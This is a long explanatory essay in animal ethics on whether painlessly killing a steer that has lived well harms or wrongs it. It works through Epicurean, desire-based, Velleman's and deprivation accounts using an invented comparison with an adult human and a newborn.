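# Whether painless killing wrongs an animal that has had a good life

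## The question, and an example to test the answers

Philosophers have long disagreed about the ethics of killing animals. Most people agree that it is wrong to make an animal suffer needlessly, but Delon notes in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* that many fewer, even among moral philosophers, think it necessarily wrong to kill one painlessly. The usual reason is that death without pain or fear isn't bad for an animal in a way that matters morally, or is much less bad than it is for a person who makes long-term plans and cares about the future.

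The dispute is partly about what to eat. Many people who object to factory farming see nothing wrong with eating animals that lived well and died painlessly. McMahan (2008) named this practice "benign carnivorism" in *Eating animals the nice way*. He says these people generally believe that animal suffering matters and that animal lives do not, "or at least not as much".

Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, splits the belief into two parts. An act that would cause an animal intense pain is wrong unless something justifies it, but an act that would kill an animal may need no justification. She calls this pair the Surprising Claim, finds it deeply puzzling, and discusses it only for animals of middling mental sophistication, such as dogs, cats, cows and pigs. Someone who accepts the second part may think there is no reason against killing a healthy cow,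 or that there is a weak reason, which the pleasure of eating beef outweighs. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, suspects that some defenders of humane farming assume there is no reason.

An early source for the belief is a footnote in Jeremy Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham founded classical utilitarianism, which is roughly the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. The footnote is mostly remembered for the question "Can they suffer?", which Bentham thought should decide whether the law protects a creature. A few lines earlier, he says that if eating animals were all that was at issue, we should be free to eat the ones we like: "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse." He explains that animals do not spend long stretches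 dreading future misery as humans do, and that the death they get at human hands usually is, and always could be, quicker and less painful than the one that awaits them in nature. But he could find no reason for tormenting them.

Neither explanation fully supports Bentham's conclusion. The absence of dread makes the animal's life better before it is killed. The comparison with nature is about how the animal dies, but the butcher also decides when. A bullock killed quickly at two, when it would otherwise have died slowly at twenty, may avoid a bad week but loses eighteen years of life. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022) raises the obvious objection that a painless death still cuts off future pleasures, which may exceed the pleasure people get from the meat. If they do, someone who counts pleasures and pains as Bentham did should oppose the killing as well. To resist this, he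 needs a further premise, that a dead animal is no worse off for being dead. He asserts this about animals that people kill as pests but gives no argument for it.

### Three questions

Bentham was answering several questions at once, and they are easier to consider separately. Is death bad for the animal that dies? If so, how bad is it compared with the same animal's pain or a human's death? Does the killer wrong the animal?

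People who agree that death harms an animal can still disagree about whether killing wrongs it. Sebo reviews *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, a 2015 collection of essays, and finds only one contributor, Christopher Belshaw, who argues that death does not harm animals such as cows in a way that matters morally. In the same book, Shelly Kagan argues that utilitarians should accept that creating a new animal can make up for killing an existing one, at least where the animals have no desires about their future, while Christine Korsgaard argues that animals have moral rights.

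Wronging someone is more than doing wrong. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, illustrates the difference with a broken promise. A man who promises to help Stephanie move house but stays at home does wrong, and he also wrongs Stephanie. He owes her the apology, and she is the one who can forgive him. Jonker contrasts this with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which somebody cuts down a redwood just for fun. Most of us would call that wrong, but it makes sense to say that the duty to leave the tree standing is owed to nobody in particular. So an individual who has been wronged has a complaint, but an act can be wrong without wronging anyone if it merely makes the world worse.

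The distinction matters a lot for farming. If killing a steer is wrong only because it leaves less good in the world, as felling the redwood does, then adding good elsewhere might make up for it. But if killing wrongs the steer, that would not be enough, just as helping someone else move house does not put things right with Stephanie.

Jonker's account suits people better than cattle, since a steer can neither accept an apology nor forgive anyone. But a newborn baby can't either, and few would conclude that nobody can wrong a baby. Others can speak up for the victim, and Jonker accepts that they may properly insist on a duty when the victim is too timid or unaware to do so.

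Nobody can wrong a thing that has no moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that an entity has moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Some philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees, with adult humans at the top and many animals lower down. Harman's example of something without moral status is a dandelion in her backyard. She harms the dandelion by putting a picnic table over it and blocking its light, but that harm gives her no reason to put the table elsewhere.

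Even someone with as much moral status as anyone else can be harmed without being wronged. A shopkeeper may lose his livelihood to a rival with a better product or a lower price. The law article *Competition Wrongs* points out that the rival is not answerable to him for the loss, however serious it is.

Conversely, a killing that does comparatively little harm can be a very serious wrong. A person killed at twenty loses far more than a person killed at ninety, but many people think the two killings are equally wrong, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the "equal wrongness thesis". There may even be wrongs that do no harm. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines an intruder who naps in a stranger's bed without damaging anything or leaving a trace. The owner is no worse off but still has a complaint.

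It is less clear how far these human cases apply to cattle. The equal wrongness thesis is about beings with full moral status, and someone who thinks a steer has less than that can say that killing it is less wrong the less it loses. But even if there is much more reason to save a human from death than to save a rabbit, it doesn't follow that the human has higher moral status, because the human may simply have more to lose.

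Philosophers who think that killing wrongs the victim often add that there is a constraint against it. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use the word for a moral restriction that may require someone not to bring about the best results and that doesn't come from a special relationship such as parenthood. A constraint against killing would rule out killing one person to save several others. Some hold that certain constraints are absolute, as Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held about intentionally killing the innocent. Others think a constraint may be broken when that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe. If there is a constraint against killing cattle, a farmer can't show that he may kill his steers just by proving that his farm leaves the world happier.

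Utilitarians can find the idea of wronging an animal a bit foreign. For them, an animal has moral status if its pleasures and pains count toward the total by which they judge an act. They can accept this without also holding that a miscalculation wrongs the animal.

### Painless killing and good lives

Painless killing is killing that causes no pain, fear or distress to the victim or to others in its group. This is a stricter standard than the "little or no pain or terror" that McMahan mentions when he describes humane farming, and real slaughter may often fall short of it. The strictness is useful because if the steer or the rest of the herd panics, anyone who objects to the killing may only be objecting to the panic.

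A good life is one with more good than bad in it for the individual who lives it. People disagree about what the good is (pleasure, getting what one wants, or a longer list of things, for example), but this makes no difference to most of the argument about killing. It does matter that the animal's future would also be good. Killing an animal that has had a happy past but has only misery ahead is a different sort of act. A vet who puts down a dog with a painful, untreatable cancer spares it days that would have been bad for it. Someone who thinks that killing healthy animals is a grave wrong can consistently approve of this, so euthanasia does little to tell the views apart, and it is best to set it aside.

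We can also set aside cases of necessity. Harman claims that killing is wrong unless something justifies it, and a family with nothing else to eat may have a justification. The dispute is over whether the killing needs a justification at all and, if it does, whether a preference for beef is enough.

### A steer, an adult and a newborn

Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a two-year-old steer (a castrated bull kept for beef) in its sleep. The steer has lived well, and no other animal notices its death. If the farmer had spared it, a neighbour with spare pasture would have kept it, and it would have lived to 20, with 10 units of good each year. For comparison, suppose someone also painlessly kills two humans in their sleep, a 40-year-old and a newborn.

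| | Age at death | Would have lived to | Good in each year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | 2 | 20 | 10 units |
| Adult human | 40 | 80 | 30 units |
| Newborn human | 0 | 80 | 30 units |

All of these numbers are invented. Nobody can measure a steer's contentment in units or compare it with a human's. The ages are at least not unfair to the farmer. McMahan puts the natural lifespan of beef cattle at about thirty to thirty-five years and the usual age at slaughter at about three. He says pigs can live for about fifteen years but are usually killed at six months, and chickens can live for about eight years but are killed before they are one. Farmers kill them this young because a full-grown animal costs money to keep and puts on no more meat.

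The three-to-one ratio between a human year and a steer's year is more open to dispute. McMahan gives some grounds for thinking that the human year contains more good, since animals miss out on achievement, creativity, knowledge, deep personal relations and the enjoyment of art. But he grants that dogs feel exuberant joy more often than many adult humans do. Someone who thinks the ratio values a steer's year too highly or too little can try another and see what changes, since a conclusion that reverses when 30 becomes 20 is not worth much.

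The newborn is there because the steer and the adult differ in too many ways at once. The adult has more good ahead of him, but he also knows that he has a future, makes plans for it and would mind losing it. The newborn has the human future without the human mind. In the 1789 footnote Bentham himself remarked that a full-grown horse or dog is far more rational than an infant of a day, a week or even a month. The Conversation's *What a pain* makes a similar comparison about killing. Experts who say that animals have no desire to go on living accept that human infants lack it too, until they are about ten months old, and yet hardly anyone would say that painlessly killing an infant is all right as far as the infant is concerned. (The last few words are needed, because parents grieve. In the example, suppose that nobody is left to mourn either human.)

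Anyone who thinks the steer's death matters little because the steer has no idea of its own future has to explain what this implies for the newborn, who has no idea of its future either. If the badness of a death depends only on how much good life is lost, then the newborn's death is worse than the adult's, which many people find hard to believe.

The views below differ over which of these results to accept. Epicureans hold that death cannot be bad for someone who no longer exists. Belshaw holds that death is bad only for those with categorical desires, which give them a reason to go on living, and he thinks cows lack such desires. On the deprivation view, death is bad for the steer to the extent that it would otherwise have had more good life. McMahan agrees that the steer loses good life but discounts the loss, because the steer now has only weak psychological ties to its future self. Peter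 Singer has argued that, for animals without a sense of their own future, a new animal with an equally good life can make up for the one that died. Defenders of humane farming consider the whole practice, without which the steer would never have lived. Philosophers who believe in animal rights, including Korsgaard and Tom Regan, hold that the steer has claims of its own, which a greater sum of happiness does not cancel.

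## The view that a painless death takes nothing an animal cares about

Other philosophers have supplied the argument that Bentham left out, in three forms. The oldest applies to every creature that dies, while the other two are meant to apply to most animals but not to adult humans.

### Nobody left to harm

The Greek philosopher Epicurus wanted to free people from the fear of death. Bradley, in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, sums up his argument briefly: when death comes we no longer exist, so there is no subject of harm. For the steer, the steps are these:

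1. If death harms the steer, there is some time at which the steer is worse off because of it.
2. Before the steer dies, it is not worse off, since its death has not happened yet.
3. After the steer dies, there is no steer to be worse off.
4. So death does not harm the steer.

Dying can hurt, but this argument is about being dead. Because the farmer kills the steer in its sleep, the only possible objection on the steer's behalf is to its being dead.

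But the argument applies equally to the 40-year-old. None of its steps depends on the victim's intelligence or plans, and Epicurus meant it for human readers. The same is true of an argument by his Roman follower Lucretius, who compared the time after we die with the time before we were born. He reasoned that because it isn't bad for us to have been born later than we might have been, it isn't bad for us to die earlier than we might. Anyone who uses either argument to defend killing cattle has to accept that a painless murder doesn't harm its victim.

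An Epicurean can still think murder wrong. *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing*, a chapter of Peter Carruthers's *The Animals Issue* (1992), describes one way to hold both views. Contractualists hold, roughly, that the moral rules are the ones rational agents would agree to live by. Such agents have projects that require them to stay alive, so they would agree not to kill one another, even if death harms nobody. Perhaps steers fall outside this agreement, but then the agreement, not Epicurus's argument, explains why we may kill the steer and not the man.

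Carruthers himself thinks that death is a harm. Suppose an uncle you have never heard of leaves you millions, and a lawyer cheats you out of the money without your ever finding out. Carruthers says the lawyer has still harmed you, because he has deprived you of things you would have enjoyed, and that death harms in the same way.

The Epicurean answers that you are still alive after the fraud, and poorer every day than you would have been, whereas the dead steer no longer exists and so isn't worse off on any day. The case shows that a harm can go unfelt, but not that there can be a harm without a living victim. To reject step 1 outright, one has to say that death can be bad for someone without being bad at any particular time, for instance because it makes their life as a whole less good than it would have been. Thomas Nagel argued that it is a mistake to demand a particular time, as David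 Velleman notes in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). Velleman agrees about people, but he thinks the demand is fair when the victim is a cow.

### Desires that give a reason to live

Carruthers points out that even if death is not a harm, people have reason to fear it, because nearly everything else they want requires staying alive. Cattle may differ from people in this respect. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from categorical desires, which are not.

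Bradley illustrates conditional desires with a bedridden woman who is very tired of living but would like someone to bring her painkillers. She wants them only if she is going to be alive, and they give her no reason to stay alive. A woman's wish to finish a novel, by contrast, gives her something to live for. One way to tell the two kinds of desire apart is by what happens to them if the person dies. The desire for painkillers lapses, as if she had never had it, but death frustrates the desire to finish the novel. If all of someone's desires are conditional, her death frustrates none of them.

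In *A Response to McMahan*, Belshaw (2024) compares a baby who dies at 16 weeks with a teenager who dies at 16 years. The baby loses more good years, yet the teenager's death seems more tragic. Belshaw's explanation is that teenagers typically have desires, hopes and plans for their future, while babies have none. Anyone who found it hard to believe that the newborn's death in our example is worse than the 40-year-old's has some reason to favor this explanation.

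Belshaw thinks that most animals are in the baby's position. Bower and Fischer, who disagree with him, quote his claim that animals "take no stance regarding their own futures" (*Categorical Desires and the Badness of Animal Death*, 2017). He allows that a dog may want its master to come home and take it for a walk, but he thinks this can't give the dog a reason to go on living.

Ruth Cigman had reached a similar conclusion in 1981, in *Death, Misfortune and Species Inequality*. Bradley reports that she thinks we must not inflict gratuitous suffering on animals but have no obligation to refrain from killing them painlessly. In her view, to have a categorical desire one must understand that death closes off a possible future for ever and leaves behind a world in which one has no part, or grasp this idea and reject it in favour of immortality. Presumably no steer can do either. Naconecy (2018)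 notes in *What Is Morally Wrong with Killing Animals* that even Bernard Rollin, who believes that animals have a right to life, admitted that he could not directly answer the argument that they have no concept of death.

Bradley objects that Cigman's test gives strange results. If there is an afterlife, a man convinced that there isn't one is wrong about what death is, but he passes the test, and it is hard to see why a false belief should help to make his death bad for him. A toddler, meanwhile, fails it. Belshaw sets a weaker requirement, that the victim can conceive of a future for itself and wants to have it.

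In 2021 Belshaw applied his view to farming in *Against Veganism*. He wrote that it is not bad for animals to die painlessly, because they lack "a consciously-formulated desire for survival". He would make an exception for self-conscious animals such as whales, elephants, chimps and even dogs, but said that these are not the animals we eat. Petrică Nițoaia, a former shepherd who writes about animal ethics, replied in Daily Philosophy's *Embracing Kindness* (2024) that people do eat whales and dogs, and that he thinks pigs and cows are as intelligent as dogs. His better objection is that many humans, including children and some old or sick people, want to go on living without ever having thought much about it. We respect their interest in staying alive, and he asks why we should not respect an animal's.

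Belshaw answered in Daily Philosophy's *Still Against Veganism*. He takes Nițoaia to be relying on a survival instinct, and says that trees have one as well. They search for water with their roots, fight disease and grow tissue over their wounds. He accepts that it is bad for a tree to sicken and die, "but not in a way that matters", and says this gives us no reason to prevent it. He thinks the same of an animal's painless death. He had already given this answer in *What is the Point of Wild Animals?* (2022) to people who cite birds setting out for Africa and squirrels hiding nuts for the winter.

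The tree example is a good answer to anyone who infers a wish to live from behaviour that keeps an animal alive, but it doesn't address Nițoaia's point about humans. Neither a steer nor a child who has never thought about death is much like a tree, because both would enjoy the life that death prevents. A tree has neither wants nor enjoyment, so even if its death doesn't matter, we can't tell whether that is because it lacks wants or because it lacks enjoyment.

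Sleep is also a problem, because the 40-year-old in our example doesn't want anything when he dies. Carruthers notes that it would be odd to count only the desires an animal has at the moment. If you had nothing better to do, you would be obliged to feed a hungry dog, but once it had eaten and fallen asleep, you could kill it without going against any of its desires. Belshaw avoids this problem for humans by counting a life that the victim wants now "or wanted earlier", a phrase Bower and Fischer quote.

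According to Naconecy, Aaron Simmons thinks that animals have standing desires too. A man who isn't thinking about death still wants to live, in the sense that he would form the wish at once if someone pointed a gun at him. In a similar sense, a sleeping pig still wants the pleasures it seeks whenever it is awake, and killing it destroys its ability to seek them. Belshaw could reply that these desires are like the desire for painkillers, because the pig will want its breakfast if it wakes up, but this gives it no reason to wake up.

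Bradley doubts that animals' desires are conditional in this way. Suppose a cow is walking toward some grass when a cannonball kills it instantly. Wanting the grass only on the condition that it would be alive seems complicated for a cow. More likely it just wanted the grass, in which case its desire was categorical and the cannonball frustrated it. Bower and Fischer also think that animals' desires are directed at the future, since desires function largely to bring about something that hasn't happened yet.

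This probably helps the steer less than it seems to. A cow that wants a mouthful of grass loses a mouthful of grass, and a steer asleep after a good meal may lose nothing. Bradley objects more generally that we shouldn't look only at the desires the victim already has. If the bedridden woman had lived a few more days, she might have found new interests and satisfied them. In that case her death seems bad for her, although she had nothing to live for when she died. Bradley notes that Belshaw, discussing a similar case, says he is "not sure".

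Attachments may be a better example of desires about the future than the desire for grass. A cow may want her calf to be safe. Unlike the wish for painkillers, this wish doesn't lapse if the cow dies, and if the calf needs her milk and protection, the wish could give her a reason to stay alive. Belshaw doubts that animals have wishes like this. In a passage that Bradley quotes, he says that wanting a mate right now is not the same sort of thing as wanting to settle down and raise a family. On his account, the cow wants her calf beside her today and will want it again tomorrow, but she never wants a future with it. A later section describes experiments on animal memory and planning that bear on who is right. A steer has no calf, but it may have a companion that it looks for in the field.

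Carruthers raises a different doubt, about whether frustrating a desire harms even a person. He imagines a woman called Astrid who leaves the solar system for good in a rocket without a radio. She has put up a statue in memory of her late husband and badly wants it to outlast her, but lightning destroys it within months. Carruthers thinks this does not harm her, since she can never know, and that rebuilding the statue would not benefit her. If he is right, death takes from the 40-year-old only the satisfaction he would have felt, and it takes that from the steer as well.

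Belshaw needn't disagree about Astrid. He can say that the harm of death is the loss of a good life, and that the loss matters only because of a desire for that life. But then we need to know why the desire is necessary, and we have little reason to think it is beyond the contrast between the baby and the teenager. Bradley complains that Belshaw offers no argument for it.

### Infants and people with severe disabilities

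Newborns have no categorical desires, and some humans with severe cognitive disabilities never develop them. If death is not bad for a steer because it doesn't want a future, then death is not bad for these humans either.

Belshaw accepts that his view also applies to some humans. In his 2022 article, he lists young children and people with certain forms of brain damage among those who lack the desires in question, and Bower and Fischer quote him as saying that it is "not bad, in the way that matters, for babies to die". They conclude that there is no point in presenting the case of babies to him as a counterexample.

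Belshaw qualifies the claim by noting that we usually have strong reasons to keep a baby alive for the sake of other people. He also thinks there is no sharp line between persons and non-persons, so he avoids contentious claims about an 18-month-old who is starting to walk and talk. But the human in our example is a newborn with nobody left to mourn it.

He goes further than the objection requires by claiming that pleasures can outweigh pains in the life of a baby or an animal but can't compensate for them. He argues that only a person can accept pain now in exchange for something better later. Since every life contains some pain, on his view there is always a reason to end the lives of babies and animals and, other people's interests aside, no reason to continue them. This implies that the farmer benefits the steer slightly by killing it, and that whoever killed the newborn benefited it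 slightly too.

People who can't believe this about the newborn need to explain how the steer differs. They would naturally answer that the newborn would have grown up to have plans and a life it valued. But this counts desires the newborn doesn't have yet, and if we may do that, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also count the pleasures the steer would have had. The answer also doesn't cover a human whose disability is permanent. Perhaps all humans have a right to life, whatever death takes from them. But then a painless killing can wrong someone without harming them, and we would have to ask whether the steer has that right too.

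### Moments that do not add up

Velleman is less interested in what a cow wants than in what it is able to care about. His argument begins with people. He holds that how good a person's life is depends on how its events fit together as a story, and is not the sum of how well off she is at each moment. One life might start in deprivation and rise to success and a peaceful retirement, while another starts in bliss and slides into misery, with the same total well-being in each. He thinks most people would call the first a better life. Similarly, if someone becomes happy after ten bad years of marriage, it is better for her if the happiness comes from working things out with her husband than if she divorces him and is just as happy with somebody else, because in the first case her efforts succeed.

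Velleman assumes that a cow can't think of itself as something that lasts through time. If so, it can't care which series of good and bad moments it gets. He adds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that lacks "the bare capacity, the equipment, to care about" it under any conditions. On this principle, a pleasant moment can be good for a cow, because the cow can care about it at the time, but a long run of pleasant moments can't be.

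Velleman anticipates the objection that each moment counts and that we can add the moments up. He replies that adding them is itself a judgment of value, because good things often don't combine by simple addition. A second egg roll is worth less to you once you have the first, so two are worth less than twice as much as one. You can think about both egg rolls together, so there is an answer to how much the pair is worth to you. A cow can't think about today and next Tuesday together, and nothing in its point of view settles whether two good days are worth twice as much as one, a bit more, or no more at all. We would have to choose the rule ourselves. Velleman concludes that a cow's good and bad moments don't add up to anything, "not even to zero".

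If he is right, we can't multiply the steer's 10 units a year by the 18 years it would have had. Strictly, we can't even give it 10 units for one year, because that figure already adds moments together.

This gives Velleman a reason, which Epicurus lacked, to apply the argument to cattle and not to people. The reply to Epicurus was that death can make a life as a whole less good without being bad at any particular time. A person can care about her life as a whole, and an early death can spoil its story. On Velleman's view, a steer can't care about its life as a whole, and the moments of that life don't add up to a total that death could reduce. Death doesn't make any of those moments worse either.

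Velleman can also account for adults who are asleep or in despair more easily than Belshaw can, because he requires only that they be able to care about their lives, not that they actually want to go on. It is less clear what he should say about newborns, who, like cows, can't think about their lives as a whole. He remarks that a cow could come to care about such things only by turning into something other than a cow. A baby, though, will come to care about them by growing up. If this potential counts as having the capacity to care, death can harm the newborn in our example, but it still can't harm a human whose disability rules out that development.

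Many things are good for creatures that have no concept of them. A baby benefits from a vaccine without knowing what a vaccine is, and Bradley makes the matching point about harm, that a thing can be bad for someone who can't understand why it is bad. These points don't refute Velleman's principle, which is only about what is good in itself. The vaccine is good for the baby as a means to being healthy and comfortable, and the baby can care about being comfortable. A counterexample would have to be good or bad in itself for an animal that can't care about it.

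Bradley compares two possible futures for a cow. In one it is tortured constantly until it dies, and in the other it is happy and free. If Velleman is right, neither future is better for the cow, because a future is a series of moments and the cow can't care about such a series. Bradley says this can't be right.

Velleman could answer that every moment of the torture is worse for the cow than any moment of the happy future, so there is always a reason to stop it. But this answer wouldn't let him say that ten years of torture are worse for a cow than ten minutes. And if a painless death can't harm an animal because the animal has only momentary wellbeing, then a vet can't benefit a suffering cow by giving it a lethal injection. There is no time at which the dead cow is better off, and no total for the injection to improve. Painful treatment that gives an animal years of comfort raises a related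 difficulty, discussed later.

Bradley thinks the principle can be repaired. A class of schoolchildren can't care about anything, but its happiness is still good because that happiness consists of the happiness of each child. Perhaps the principle should apply only to goods that are something over and above their parts. A life story of early hardship and later success is such a good, so a cow, which can't care about it, can't benefit from it. But the cow can benefit from a series of pleasant afternoons, because the series is just the afternoons and the cow can care about each as it comes.

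Velleman would say that this still assumes something about how the afternoons combine. He is right that nothing in a steer's mind settles whether two good years are worth exactly twice as much as one. But we can think death is bad for the steer without an exact figure, as long as eighteen more good years would be better for it than none. Velleman denies that they would be because he thinks a steer can't care about long stretches of its life. For the same reason, he would have to deny that eighteen years of contentment are better for it than eighteen years of torture.

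## The view that death harms by taking away future good

If good years add up, even roughly, we can say that death deprives the steer of the eighteen good years it would otherwise have had, without asking what the steer wants or understands. Most philosophers who think that death harms anyone explain the harm in this way, and they call this the deprivation view.

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, gave the view its best-known modern statement. He argues that if death is bad, it is bad because of what we lose, since being dead isn't like anything. On his view, we value what goes on in a life, such as perceiving, wanting, doing and thinking, and not just having a working body. Almost anyone, he says, would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying twenty years later without waking up. He also holds that more of what we value is better than less, and that Bach had more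 of it than Schubert because he lived longer.

### How large the loss is

Fred Feldman made the comparison more exact. As Bergstrom (2014) explains, Feldman compares possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. The value of a world for an individual is everything in it that is good for that individual minus everything that is bad. To find out how bad a death is, we compare the world in which the victim would have lived on with the actual one:

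Badness of a death = value of the life the individual would have had − value of the life it had

Suppose that the past years of the steer and the adult were as good as the years ahead of them. Then the figures are these:

| | Life it would have had | Life it had | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | 20 × 10 = 200 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 180 |
| Adult human | 80 × 30 = 2,400 | 40 × 30 = 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Newborn human | 80 × 30 = 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |

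Health economists make similar calculations. Sandøe and Christiansen (2007), in *The value of animal life*, describe the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies the years a patient lives by how good those years are. A year in full health scores 1 and death scores 0. If someone is indifferent between five healthy years and ten in a wheelchair, a year in a wheelchair scores 0.5. They also describe a Danish health minister who pointed out in an interview that money spent on hip replacements bought several times more quality-adjusted life years than money spent on heart transplants, and who lost her post the next day. Many people dislike treating a longer life and a more comfortable one as amounts of the same thing. The deprivation view requires only the weaker claim that a longer good life is better than a shorter one, but the exact figures in the table do depend on multiplying years by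 quality.

The victim's past is the same whether it dies or lives on, so it cancels out of the subtraction. If the steer had spent its first two years in misery, it would still lose 180 units by dying. So the farmer can't make the loss smaller by treating his cattle well before he kills them, and he may make it larger, because a healthy, contented animal tends to have more good ahead of it. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that we may kill an animal because it has lived well. On the deprivation view, we can be glad that the steer had two good years, but they don't make up for the eighteen it lost.

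### Why the steer need not understand the loss

Bradley uses this view to argue that death is sometimes bad for cows. Death is bad for an individual if and only if it makes the value of that individual's whole life lower than it would otherwise have been. Cows feel pleasure and pain, and some cows that die would have had more pleasure than pain if they had lived. The argument requires only that a cow can have good days, so it applies even if cows have no concept of death, sense of themselves or plans.

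Belshaw's tree has no good days to lose, so someone who holds this view can treat its death differently from the steer's. People who think pleasure isn't the only good can count other losses too. Story, in *The Badness of Death for Sociable Cattle*, argues that death is bad for a human if it destroys rich and meaningful relationships, and that cattle can have similar relationships. If so, a steer with a companion may lose that relationship as well as the pleasure of grazing.

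Nagel, like Carruthers with his cheating lawyer, thinks that a harm can go unfelt, so he rejects the objection that nothing can be bad for someone who never minds it. He adds that if a betrayal is already a misfortune before we discover it, we can see why the discovery hurts. In a case closer to death, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining wants. The man doesn't mind, but most of us would think that something terrible had happened to him. To explain why, we have to compare his condition with the life he could be leading, rather than look at how he feels.

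Velleman could fairly say that the injured man has lost a life story he was once able to care about, and that the steer never had one. But the case still shows that someone can suffer a real loss without being able to notice it. If the steer's good days count at all, losing them can be a loss of this kind. According to *What Is Morally Wrong with Killing Animals*, Tom Regan also held that death harms animals by depriving them of future satisfactions, whether or not they prefer to stay alive.

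Nagel also answers Lucretius, who thought that dying early is no worse than being born late. The steer's death at two takes time from it, because it would otherwise have been alive at three. But it lost no time by being born late, since a calf born three years earlier would have been a different calf.

### What would have happened otherwise

The steer loses 180 units only because a neighbour would have kept it. Godfrey-Smith (2022) points out in *Food and Farming* that farm animals would die anyway, and that the people who kill them decide when and how. We are therefore comparing one death with a later one. If the steer would have died slowly at 20, and its last weeks would have subtracted 10 units, the farmer took 170 units from it rather than 180. If it would have starved the following week, he took almost nothing, and may even have benefited it by sparing it starvation.

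Nagel considered whether death is a misfortune only when it comes earlier than is normal for the species. Keats's death in his twenties seems tragic and Tolstoy's at 82 does not, and perhaps a limit that is normal for a species is no misfortune, as blindness is none for a mole. This would not justify killing beef cattle at two or three, since that is a normal age for them to die only because farmers kill them then. Nagel concluded that normality seems irrelevant, because it might still be good for us to live longer even though we will all die within a few decades.

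Philosophers usually compare the actual world with the "nearest" possible world in which the victim doesn't die, meaning the one that differs least from ours. Bradley's 2009 book *Well-being and Death* relies on a principle of this kind. A review of the book, also titled *Well-being and Death*, states the principle as follows: an event is bad for someone to the extent that the actual world is worse for them than the nearest world in which the event doesn't occur.

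This view has a problem when something else would have killed the victim soon afterwards. Ekendahl (2012) asks us to suppose that Charles XII of Sweden had escaped the bullet that killed him. If a second bullet would have hit him a moment later, the first deprived him of only a moment of life.

Many farm animals may be in the king's position. Solis (2021), in *How Much Does Slaughter Harm Humanely Raised Animals?*, argues that slaughter ordinarily "hardly deprives" them of any good life. Solis imagines Annie, a cow who had a pleasant life on a typical humane farm until she was slaughtered this morning. Otherwise, she would most likely have been slaughtered a little later, perhaps because a machine broke down, or have escaped into the wild, where domesticated cows tend to do badly. Her owners have neither the money nor the inclination to keep her into old age, and there are few sanctuaries,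 so she lost very little. Solis finds this hard to believe, and says it may either support humane farming or give us a reason to revise the deprivation view.

The second option looks better. If the size of the loss depends on what this farmer would have done next, then the more determined he is to kill Annie, the less she loses when he does. A steer whose owner would certainly have killed it tomorrow loses only a day, or about 0.03 units. But if kidnappers shoot a man today whom they would certainly have shot tomorrow, it would be bizarre to say that they took only a day from him. We can avoid this by comparing everything the kidnappers do with what would have happened if they had left him alone, in which case he loses the rest of his life. We can do the same for Annie by asking how long she would have lived if nobody had intended to slaughter her. Defenders of humane farming will answer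 that she would then never have existed, which is an argument about the whole practice that a later section considers.

Now suppose there is no neighbour, and the farmer says truthfully that if he doesn't kill the steer he will turn it out to starve. Can he defend the killing as the best thing for the steer? Mund (2023), in *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter*, considers a similar case, in which a farmer called Frank kills his hen Connie, who could have had five more pleasant years in his care. If Frank would otherwise have stopped caring for her, she was better off dead.

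Mund compares Frank to Angry Alastair, who will stab you tomorrow unless he slaps you today. The slap leaves you better off than you would otherwise be, but it is still wrong, because Alastair could do neither. So an act can be excused as the best thing for the victim only if it is best both given what the agent will actually do later and assuming that he meets his obligations to the victim as far as he can. Frank knowingly created Connie, a hen that would need care, and Mund thinks that anyone who does this must provide for the animal's basic needs or find somebody else who will. If Frank did so, Connie would be better off alive, so his plan to neglect her doesn't excuse killing her.

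Mund accepts that Frank probably has no such duty, all things considered, if caring for Connie would mean going malnourished and dying decades early, or leaving his child with a debilitating illness that he could otherwise afford to treat. But if a sanctuary would take her for a small fee, he should pay it unless he is very poor. The farmer in our example doesn't even have to pay a fee, although he does have to give up the money he would get for the beef.

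None of this changes how much Connie would in fact lose. A hen with a negligent owner may lose little when she dies, and her owner may still have no right to use this as an excuse. But if a drought has destroyed the pasture and nobody can feed the cattle, killing them may be the kindest thing to do.

### When the steer is worse off

Epicureans will ask when the steer suffers this loss. Nagel thinks the question need not have an answer. Shakespeare has been dead much longer than Proust, but we don't think he has therefore suffered more harm from death. Nagel thinks that for death to be a loss, it is enough that the victim existed at a definite time and place and will never have any more life.

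Bradley says in *Well-being and death* that death is bad for its victim at the times when the victim would have been living well. On this account, the steer is worse off for being dead at three, at ten and at nineteen, but not after twenty, when it would have been dead anyway. It loses 10 units in each of the eighteen years, which adds up to the total in the table. On the same account, Shakespeare's death is no longer bad for him, because he would have died centuries ago anyway.

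To explain how a dead steer can be worse off at three than it would have been, Bradley has to say that its wellbeing is then zero. Critics reply that the dead have no level of wellbeing at all, just as a person without a bank account doesn't have a balance of zero. Feit, who once defended a somewhat different account, thinks Bradley's is correct. He lists Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher among the philosophers who hold that death harms its victim before it happens. Their view avoids assigning a level of wellbeing to a steer that no longer exists, but it implies that a contented steer is already badly off this afternoon if the farmer is going to kill it tonight.

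The critics may well be right about the zero. Even so, Nagel's answer is still available, and the steer's life as a whole is still 180 units worse than it would have been without the killing. This won't satisfy anyone who insists that a harm must occur at a particular time, but they will then share Velleman's difficulty in explaining how a lethal injection can benefit a suffering cow.

### The newborn

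If a newborn who dies loses twice as much good life as a young adult who dies, the deprivation view implies that the newborn's death is twice as bad. Campbell, in a chapter on rationing health care, reports that McMahan and several other philosophers think this is wrong. McMahan holds that even in such a case, death is typically worse for the young adult. Changing the value assigned to a year of human life would not make the deprivation view agree with him, because it changes both losses in the same proportion.

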